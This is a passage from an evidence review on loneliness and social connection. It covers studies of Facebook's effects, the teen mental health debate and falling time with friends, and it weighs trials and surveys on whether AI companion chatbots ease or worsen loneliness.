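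Fischer then worked out what the data would look like if nothing had changed since 1985 except that a random fifth of people were wrongly recorded as naming nobody. Before weighting, 8.9% of the 1985 sample had named nobody, so the figure for 2004 would be

8.9 + 0.20 × (100 − 8.9) ≈ 27%

The actual unweighted figure was 25%. The match doesn't prove that such an error happened, and Fischer could not say what had caused it.

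Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin's 2013 article, whose abstract appears in Lewis's *Buddy system* (2013), identifies interviewers as a likely source of error. It reports that some interviewers in 2004 recorded highly improbable levels of isolation. Interviewers can also learn that every name means more work, and may stop pressing for names when someone hesitates. In the 2010 survey, differences between interviewers were larger in two versions of the questionnaire that gave them more opportunity to learn this or to get tired.

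The original authors conceded some over-reporting of isolation, but in *Models and Marginals*, their reply to Fischer, they maintained that any plausible model of the data showed networks shrinking. A separate Pew Research Center survey, *Social Isolation and New Technology* (2009), supports part of their case. It tested whether phones and the internet were to blame, and concluded that isolation was at most slightly higher than in 1985, although people's core networks had become smaller and less diverse. A forecast should therefore give almost no weight to the reported dramatic rise in people with no confidant, though a modest fall in the number of confidants is still possible.

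### What happened when Facebook arrived, and when people left it

Three later studies come much closer to showing cause and effect, though they focus more on mood and mental health than on friendship. Their designs differ in useful ways.

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Mental health in the two groups had not been diverging before Facebook arrived, which makes it more likely that Facebook caused the difference afterwards.

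Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with about 20 times as many people. They paid one group $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. They paid the control group $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced quitting and being paid for it.

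| Study | People | Estimated effect of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's arrival at colleges, 2004–06 | About 360,000 survey responses | Mental health 0.085 SD worse |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 users | Well-being 0.09 SD worse |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 users | Mood 0.060 SD worse |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 users | Mood 0.041 SD worse |

These effects are small and all in the same direction. The Instagram result is the least certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The college estimate also has a wide confidence interval, from about 0.02 to 0.15 SD.

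Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival increased the share of students with depression by 2 percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. They calculate that Facebook could account for 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. That figure assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years, which is doubtful. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that the early site had profiles and friend lists but no content feed and no general photo sharing.

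The students who suffered most were those with more reason to feel left out, including students who lived off campus, were poorer or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank, but not their beliefs about other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that the site probably did harm by encouraging students to compare themselves with others. This mechanism is different from displacement, and AI companions mostly lack it because apps such as Replika do not show users photographs of their peers socializing without them.

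Loneliness gets little attention in these studies. Neither the college study's mental health index nor the 2020 trial's mood index included it. The 2018 trial included the three-question loneliness scale, but the clear improvements were in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. A smaller experiment by Melissa Hunt and colleagues (2018), *No More FOMO*, found that loneliness fell when students limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. With 143 students, however, it could reliably detect only effects of nearly half an SD or more.

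The trials also had conflicting results on what social media displaces. People who left Facebook in 2018 reported spending more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. In 2020 the researchers recorded some participants' phone use and found that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. If Instagram mainly displaces other apps, quitting it won't improve someone's friendships much.

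In a 2025 experiment, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 adults to block all mobile internet on their phones for two weeks, so that they could not simply switch to another app. Calls and texts were still allowed. Participants spent more time with people in person, and their mental health improved. They had volunteered to cut down, and many did not keep the block on throughout, so the result may not apply to everyone. Still, it suggests that the phone as a whole can displace time with people in person even if no single app does.

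### Why quitting alone is not the same as never having Facebook

In principle, a rollout study can find harms that a deactivation trial misses. Suppose students used to hear about parties by chatting in the dining hall, and then everyone moved to Facebook. A student who deactivates her account doesn't get those conversations back, because her friends are still on Facebook, and she no longer hears about the parties. A deactivation trial would compare her with students who kept Facebook, so Facebook might appear to be good for her social life. A rollout study would compare the whole college with one that didn't have Facebook yet, where students still chatted in the dining hall.

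The available results don't show this gap, however. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival increased severe depression by 0.07 SD, while in the 2018 trial its effect on whether people had felt depressed was 0.09 SD. They take the similarity as a sign that the harm to depression came mainly from students' own use of Facebook. About 85% of students joined, so if only users were affected, the effect of Facebook on each user's mental health would be

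0.085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.10 SD

which is also close to the result of the 2018 trial. The comparison is loose because the studies are more than a decade apart and measured different things. Collective harm could also have been present in both periods but hidden by some other difference, such as the greater appeal of the later Facebook.

There is better evidence that people feel trapped. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. But they would pay $28 and $10, respectively, if the other students at their college would leave too. Many apparently used these platforms mainly because others did.

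This problem should be smaller in a trial that takes AI away from its users, since a chatbot works just as well when none of the user's friends have it. But it doesn't disappear, because someone who gives up Replika may still have friends who are less available because they spend time talking to ChatGPT.

### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health after about 2012. Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) is the best-known version of the argument. Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who study young people and technology, think the evidence is far too weak to support it.

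Haidt and Twenge can point first to timing. According to the US government's national drug use and health survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2021) found that loneliness at school increased between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of 37 countries. That makes purely American explanations, such as school shootings or the opioid crisis, less convincing. Even Fischer, who thinks most alarms about loneliness are false, allows that American teenagers since 2010 may be an exception.

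Their other main argument is that the harm is collective. If all of a girl's classmates are on Instagram, staying off it could leave her isolated, so she may be no happier than they are. A survey comparing users with non-users would then show almost no difference, even if Instagram had made the whole class lonelier.

The sceptics' best-known result comes from just such a comparison. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed data on 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about

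√0.004 ≈ 0.06

Haidt replies that this figure combines boys with girls and social media with television and games. He puts the correlation for girls and social media alone at 0.15 to 0.20, which would still account for only 2% to 4% of the variation and wouldn't show which came first. Taylor Heffer and colleagues (2019) surveyed teenagers repeatedly and found that girls with more depressive symptoms later used social media more, while heavier use did not predict later symptoms. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that researchers commonly find this pattern, and that blaming phones could distract from causes such as poverty, violence and discrimination.

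The sceptics also have some evidence from whole populations, where collective harm should appear. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared 72 countries as Facebook spread through them and found no sign that well-being fell with its adoption, though the study covered everyone aged 15 and over and so could have missed harm to young girls. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared English secondary schools that restricted phones with schools that allowed them, and found no difference in pupils' mental well-being. But pupils could still use their phones at home, and those at the restrictive schools did not spend less time on them overall.

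The experiments with adults don't settle the dispute. The 2020 trial found that Instagram did the most harm to women under 25, as Haidt would expect, while Facebook did the most harm to people over 35, which his argument did not predict. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and nobody in the trial was under 18. Both sides also rely heavily on survey correlations, but the researchers found that ordinary methods of adjusting such correlations gave answers that differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

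Haidt and Twenge have shown that many teenagers' mental health declined in the 2010s. Their argument about collective harm explains why the sceptics' correlations can't rule out a large effect, but it isn't evidence that there is one. The best evidence of harm comes from the college rollout, where the effect was modest. On present evidence, social media probably made some teenagers' mental health worse, and girls' more than boys', but it is unlikely to account for most of the decline.

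Australia is running the largest test of the collective argument. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required major platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In January 2026, its online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure measures enforcement rather than how many teenagers stopped using the platforms, since one teenager can have several accounts and open new ones. The law has been in force for less than a year, so no evaluation can yet show a lasting effect on friendship or loneliness.

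Even with more time, the effect will be hard to isolate. The law applied to the whole country on one day, so researchers can't compare places that adopted it earlier with places that adopted it later. They could compare Australians just below 16 with those just above it, but the two groups often share classes and friends. If the law brings back lunchtime conversation, both groups will benefit and the comparison will miss it. Comparing Australia with a similar country, such as New Zealand, avoids that problem but can't separate the law's effect from other differences between the countries.

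A trial in Bradford, in northern England, is better suited to testing Haidt's claim of collective harm. Orben and her colleagues planned to randomly assign whole school year groups, rather than individual pupils, to limits on social media use, so most of a pupil's friends at school would cut down at the same time. If Haidt is right, the benefits should be clearly larger than in the trials where people quit alone.

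### Less time with friends

Time diaries avoid the problems of asking people to name confidants. The American Time Use Survey has collected diaries since 2003. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie used it in *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship* (2023) to track the average time people spent socialising with friends in person.

| Year | Minutes a day with friends |
|---|---|
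| 2003 | 60 |
| 2019 | 34 |
| 2020 | 20 |

The pandemic explains only the last part of the fall in time spent with friends, since 26 of the 40 minutes lost by 2020 had already been lost by 2019. The fall was even larger among people aged 15 to 24, who spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 40 minutes in 2020, according to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness.

Time with people recovered only partly after the pandemic. Using the same survey, Derek Thompson reported in *The Anti-Social Century* (2025) that Americans spent over 20% less time socialising in person in 2023 than in 2003, and that people under 25 spent over 35% less. These figures include socialising with family, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

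Activity with friends dropped during the 2010s as smartphones spread, but Fischer doubts that smartphones caused the drop. He points out that people mostly use phones to message friends they also see in person, which should lead to more contact. He also notes that the drop was heavily concentrated among unmarried young adults, although nearly everyone got a smartphone. He suggests several other explanations, including video games, streaming and the growing number of young adults who live with their parents.

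Living with parents can't explain much of it. Among Americans aged 25 to 35, the share who did so rose from 10% in 2000 to 17% in 2020. Even if those extra 7 people in every 100 had stopped seeing friends altogether, the average for their age group would have fallen by only about 7%. Across all ages, time with friends fell by

(60 − 34) ÷ 60 ≈ 43%

between 2003 and 2019. The decline in marriage doesn't help either, because single people usually spend more time with friends than married people do, so a rise in their numbers should have pushed the average up.

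Games and streaming are more plausible explanations, since they give people a reason to stay at home in the evening, as television did. They also complicate the question about smartphones. Watching Netflix on a phone can substitute for seeing friends, while messaging is a channel for keeping in touch with them, but the diaries record an evening of either as being at home without friends. Nobody has yet separated the two uses well enough to say how much of the decline each accounts for.

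Less time with friends doesn't necessarily mean fewer friends. Fischer found that the number of friends Americans reported probably didn't change between 1970 and 2010, even though they had far fewer dinner parties. They met more outside the home and communicated more overall. Some surveys suggest that people had fewer friends by the end of the 2010s, but the changes are recent and limited to a few measures. Fischer also found no long-term rise in adult loneliness. If time with friends really fell by more than two fifths while adult loneliness stayed about the same, forecasters can't assume that people would become much lonelier if AI companions reduced that time by a similar amount.

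### How Turkle's forecasts have fared

Sherry Turkle, the MIT psychologist who also worried about online dating, published *Alone Together: Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other* in 2011. She drew on many years of interviews and of watching children and older people with robots such as Paro. She argued that people were choosing messages over conversation because messages were easier to control, and that they were becoming willing to accept machines as companions. She feared that they would end up constantly connected and lonelier.

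Turkle was right that people would spend less time together, though this was not obvious from the statistics available in 2011. In five European countries, Leopoldina Fortunati and colleagues found that people socialised in person about as much in 2009 as in 1996, and that those with mobile phones or internet access socialised more, according to an abstract in Lewis. Fischer's American data up to 2010 were also reassuring about friendship. Much of the decline that now seems to support Turkle came after she wrote, so she deserves some credit for anticipating it. Whether she was right about the cause depends on how much of the decline phones caused.

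Her forecast about loneliness has been less accurate. American adults have not become clearly lonelier over the long term, apart from a rise during the pandemic that had mostly faded by 2023. She may prove right about teenagers, though the evidence that they have become lonelier is stronger than the evidence that phones caused it.

The claim that phones spoil conversation once seemed to have experimental support. In 2013, Przybylski, now a leading sceptic of claims that technology harms teenagers, and Netta Weinstein found that the mere presence of a phone made pairs of people feel less close, especially when they discussed something personally meaningful. But John Crowley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and did not find the effect. A phone that someone keeps checking may well be worse than one lying on a table, so Turkle's complaint could still be justified.

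Turkle's predictions were most accurate on artificial companions. In 2011, when the only ones available were toys and a few expensive robots and Replika was six years away, she argued that people were emotionally ready for machines that only appeared to care about them. The number of people who now confide in chatbots supports her claim. Weizenbaum had seen the same readiness in his secretary in 1966, but Turkle expected it to become ordinary. More worryingly, she predicted that people who got used to such company would expect less from each other. A decline in time spent with friends can't confirm that, because people can see a friend less often and still expect as much from them. To test it, researchers would have to ask people what they expect from their friends, both before and after they start using an AI companion.

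## Trials that give people an AI companion for days or weeks

Turkle relied on interviews and observation, but researchers have also run trials that randomly assign people to talk to an AI companion. These trials show fairly consistently that a chat makes people feel less lonely within minutes. Most of those that checked after two weeks or more found no lasting benefit, and none clearly found that the chatbot made people lonelier. Much of the apparent disagreement between trials comes from what the researchers compared the chatbot with and when they asked about loneliness.

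### Relief straight after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most optimistic results. In one experiment, online participants spent 15 minutes with an AI companion, with another participant, on YouTube or doing nothing. Just before and just after, they rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point version of the three-question scale.

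| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not a significant change) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The researchers conclude that the companion eased loneliness about as much as a person did. The two falls, 6.8 and 7.1 points, are certainly close, but the groups were small. Dividing each fall by its t statistic gives its standard error, so the margin of error on the gap between them is

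1.96 × √((6.76 ÷ 3.85)² + (7.11 ÷ 2.48)²) ≈ 6.6 points

A stranger could therefore have been twice as helpful as the chatbot, or hardly helpful at all.

Asking people about loneliness before the chat might have prompted them to report an improvement afterwards. In a later experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used a bot that did only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations. The earlier question therefore can't explain the relief.

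De Freitas and colleagues think loneliness fell mainly because people felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to listen with attention, empathy and respect. They tested this with 1,381 people and three bots built on the same model, GPT-4. The first was the caring companion, called Jessie, the second was an assistant that would help with any topic but in an impersonal tone, and the third was the limited arithmetic and grammar bot. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited bot. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited bot. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for at least twice as much of Jessie's advantage as the bot's conversational skill did.

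Because the researchers assigned the bots at random, we can be fairly confident that Jessie's caring style mattered. It's less clear that feeling heard was the reason. Participants rated how heard they felt at the same time as their loneliness, and someone whose mood had just lifted might have rated Jessie a better listener. The caring version also differed in several ways, including its name, its tone and probably the topics people raised.

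The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, and so creates no meaningful connection. This can be consistent with ratings from a 15-minute chat, because someone can feel that a chatbot listened well and still think that nobody knows them.

### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues ran a week-long trial to test whether the effects of daily chats accumulate. One group of 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day with a version of the AI companion Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. A control group of 362 answered the loneliness questions once a day but did not chat. Just after chatting, the companion group was significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, and less lonely by smaller margins on the other three. On average, a chat lowered loneliness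 from 36.6 to 30.7, or by 0.20 SD.

Those comparisons use the companion group's scores at their best moment of the day. It is more informative to compare the control group with the companion group *before* each chat. The researchers' model implies that the control group's average was about 5.2 points above the companion group's average after chatting:

30.7 + 5.2 ≈ 36

Before chatting, the companion group's average loneliness score was 36.6, almost the same as that of people without a companion. The relief from one chat seems to have worn off by the next. De Freitas has since described the relief as acute rather than durable.

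Both groups became less lonely over the week. The control group's loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day, although its members only filled in a questionnaire. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed that decline to the chatbot. Some participants may also have reported feeling less lonely after each chat partly because they expected to. A third group, who only imagined a week of chatting, predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points, not far from the actual 5.9.

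Nobody in these experiments measured how many minutes or hours the relief lasted. If it lasted an hour, its effect on a person's average loneliness over 16 waking hours would be

0.20 × (1 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.01 SD

which is tiny. Even so, an hour's relief could be worth a lot to someone who is miserable at 3 a.m. and has nobody to call.

The psychologists Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested for a more lasting effect by randomly assigning 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

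Loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner and by about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But Sam improved students' negative moods compared with the one-sentence journal. In an interview with Hepburn for *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li called this a "digital painkiller" because it eased the symptom without reducing the loneliness.

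The main objection is that the human pairs had an advantage. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, and De Freitas both point out that these pairs met briefly face to face in the laboratory before they started texting. That meeting could explain part of the gap between Sam and the human partners, but not why two weeks with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence a day. De Freitas also questioned whether Sam could remember earlier conversations, but Li told Hepburn that it could.

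The result is also limited because most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with and each group had only about 99 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 SD or more. Adjusting for students' initial loneliness might lower that to about 0.2 SD, but the trial could still have missed a benefit of 0.1 SD. Dunn suggests that chatbots may be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults, than to students surrounded by possible friends.

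The trial also complicates the explanation based on feeling heard. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so receiving empathy was not enough to reduce loneliness by day 15. Li's team suspects that people also need to give support, because the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A human partner could also offer more than conversation. About a third of the pairs exchanged contact details, and a classmate can invite someone to a study group or a party. The trial in effect compared a chatbot with an introduction to a possible friend, which is a fair test of whether universities should offer first-year students a chatbot or a texting partner.

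Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked a different question: whether a commercial companion app affects people's social lives more than another pastime on a screen. They assigned 183 adults to at least 10 minutes a day of either Replika or *New York Times* word games for 21 days, and checked time-stamped screenshots to make sure they did it. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference in loneliness, in satisfaction with friends and family, or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, however, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was

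2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45 SD

so they could have missed even a moderate benefit or harm.

The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would suggest that Replika complements friendship. But the statements they used, such as "I want or need company right now", could equally describe someone whose needs Replika had failed to meet.

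Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a separate social health scale changed no more than other users' scores. This gives forecasters reason to be cautious about surveys in which users credit a companion with improving their social lives.

### Heavier use and worse outcomes

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can show whether voice is better than text, but not whether ChatGPT is better than no chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising with other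 people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that the season or holidays could explain both changes.

The first version of the paper reported that, after adjusting for how long people talked, those who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, by about 0.05 SD at most. But being assigned to voice made people talk for longer, and adjusting for a consequence of the assignment can create differences between groups that were alike at the start. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

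More worryingly, people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but let people decide how long to continue beyond five minutes. As with the heavier internet users in HomeNet, something else in their lives may have changed. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week might become lonelier and spend 20 minutes a night telling ChatGPT about it, so long chats would correlate with loneliness even if they helped him.

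The random assignment does allow a rough check of whether longer chats are harmful. People assigned the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned to type, and the assignment caused that difference. If longer chats were very harmful, the voice group should have ended up lonelier, but it didn't. This is only weak evidence, because about two extra minutes a day is a small increase and the voice might have had a benefit that cancelled the harm. A proper test would require assigning the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

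### Liking it less and wanting it more

Whether AI companions displace friends in the long run depends partly on whether people keep wanting to use them. The best evidence on this comes from a four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, who distinguish liking (how pleasant or engaging people find the chatbot) from wanting (the urge to go on using it). The two usually go together, but in addictions people can want something more while enjoying it less.

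At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, especially with the warmer versions. Yet they grew sadder when conversations ended, and people with warmer versions were 5.8 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. A moderately warm chatbot had the strongest effects, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

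The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more and like it less. That figure sounds alarming, but wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share with both would be

0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 28%

which is more than the share the researchers found. The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, instead of politics with a colder version, it was about one in 11.

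Few people kept using their companion after other trials ended, which suggests that most don't become very attached. Li's team kept the chat rooms open for an extra week, and 14% of the students with Sam kept chatting, compared with 33% of those with a human partner. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept going, compared with 62% of the people who had played word games. But these people hadn't sought out a companion, and strong attachment in a small minority would barely show in these figures.

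Warmth made no clear difference to social health, a score that Kirk and colleagues based on loneliness and social connection. They estimated a benefit of 0.04 SD, with a margin of error from a harm of 0.02 to a benefit of 0.10, which is precise enough to rule out a large effect over four weeks. People who talked about emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations may have taken the place of something better.

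Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also studied people who used AI for social purposes. That study and Kirk's found little change in well-being, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial that took AI away from its users.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

The table compares only the results for loneliness and leaves out mood and attachment. In Kirk's trial, loneliness was part of the wider score for social health.

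| Trial | What the chatbot was compared with | When people rated their loneliness | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Straight after the chat | Less lonely, about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, 7 days | A daily questionnaire | Straight after each chat | Less lonely on 4 of 7 days |
| Li, Dunn and colleagues, 14 days | A fellow student or one sentence a day | Day 15 | No better than the sentence, and worse than the student |
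| Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Word games | Days 7, 14 and 21 | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues, 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | End of the trial | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | End of the trial | No clear difference |

In the 15-minute experiment, the companion's measured benefit depended on what it was compared with, even though the chatbot and the loneliness measure stayed the same. The companion lowered loneliness by 11.7 points more than doing nothing and 3.7 points more than YouTube, but by 0.4 points less than another person did. Doing nothing meant sitting alone without a phone, which made people lonelier, so almost any activity would have seemed helpful by comparison.

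The timing of the loneliness measurement matters just as much. In the week-long trial, the companion group was less lonely than the control group after chatting but not before. These results are compatible with Li's, because participants in Li's trial didn't rate their overall loneliness until the day after the two weeks ended. The week-long trial's results also resemble evidence that favourite television programmes provide brief relief.

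Some of the trials that found no difference could have missed a benefit. Fang's and Kirk's teams compared chatbots with other chatbots at the end of the month, so a benefit that all the versions shared would not have shown up. Only Li's trial and Guingrich and Graziano's compared several weeks of a companion with no companion, and both were small. Together they make a large lasting benefit unlikely, at least for people who are not very isolated, but they don't rule out a small one.

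One longer trial did find a benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students used a wellness app about three and a half days a week for six weeks. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those with it. The students without it had no substitute activity, so some of the difference could come from taking part in a programme and expecting it to work. The app's purpose could also explain some of the difference. De Freitas describes a six-week trial of this kind in which students also felt more connected to their university. Sam was meant to be a friend, whereas a wellness app that encourages students to take part in university life may complement human contact.

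The trials also differ from real life in who gets the chatbot. People who download Replika want a companion, while most trials give one to whoever enrols. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design as Fang's. When the researchers gave people personal topics to discuss, 43% of conversations involved emotional support, compared with 10% when people could talk about anything. AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, though it changed preferences even among those who hadn't. Trials that assign a companion to everyone may therefore understate how much companions help the people who seek them out. They may also understate the harm, because those people are likely to use a companion for far longer than 10 minutes a day.

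## Year-long studies of users, and a trial that took AI away

Trials that give people a companion for a few weeks can't show what happens to those who seek one out and keep it for a year, so researchers have surveyed such users, followed some for 12 months and analysed their online posts. Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots for company, but it is much less clear that the chatbots make them lonelier. The best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from a trial that took AI away from ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for tasks.

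### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Robert Kraut, who led HomeNet in the 1990s, is a co-author.

How common companionship appears to be among these Character.AI users depends on the measure. Only 11.8% gave it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Some of this was role-play, in which an affectionate scene may just be part of a story.

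The researchers measured well-being with six questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being. But among people who used them equally intensively, those who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than the rest. The paper labels this figure as standardized, but other numbers in the same model make sense only as points on the scale. The scale's SD, worked out from the figures for its six questions, is about 1.32, so the gap is

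0.48 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 0.36 SD

That gap is large for this field, but its size depends on what the researchers adjusted for. It fell to 0.22 points when they adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead of the intensity of use. They also surveyed everyone only once, so unhappiness could have led people to seek companionship rather than resulted from it. People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to come for companionship. Single people were about 5 percentage points less likely to do so than people with partners, which counts against the idea that AI companions mainly substitute for a romantic partner.

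The gap was wider among people who used chatbots intensively and among those who confided in them more. Both results appeared only when the researchers defined companionship users by their main reason for using chatbots, which left about 133 people. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead used people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own university, reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. The paper's figures point the other way. In its model, the difference in well-being between two people who are one SD apart in intensity of use is

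0.25 − 0.11 × (network size, in SDs above the average)

For people one SD below the average in network size, heavier use therefore went with well-being 0.36 points higher, compared with 0.14 points for people one SD above. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but the same numbers could equally mean that heavy use suits people with few friends. In the survey, people who came for companionship had lower well-being whether their networks were large or small, so there was no sign that a chatbot made up for a lack of friends.

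### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to establish whether loneliness comes before or after people turn to chatbots for company. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 people completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. This could mean regular conversation or just asking for advice on a life decision.

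People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn repeated the analysis with a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, feeling less connected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. They describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

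In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how stable the two measures are. A person's sense of isolation can change within months, but their general sense of connection is closer to a fixed self-image, which a chatbot would be unlikely to change much.

Measurement error is another possible explanation. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, which gives only a rough idea of how someone feels. Suppose two women both say they are "sometimes" isolated, but one is lonelier and therefore talks to ChatGPT more. At the next survey she is more likely to answer "often", even if nothing has changed. Her chatbot use would then seem to have predicted a rise in isolation, when she was already lonelier at the first survey. The broader measure reduces this problem, and with it the effect of chatbot use was no longer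 clear. Both explanations fit the results, and a survey with several questions about recent isolation could help to decide between them.

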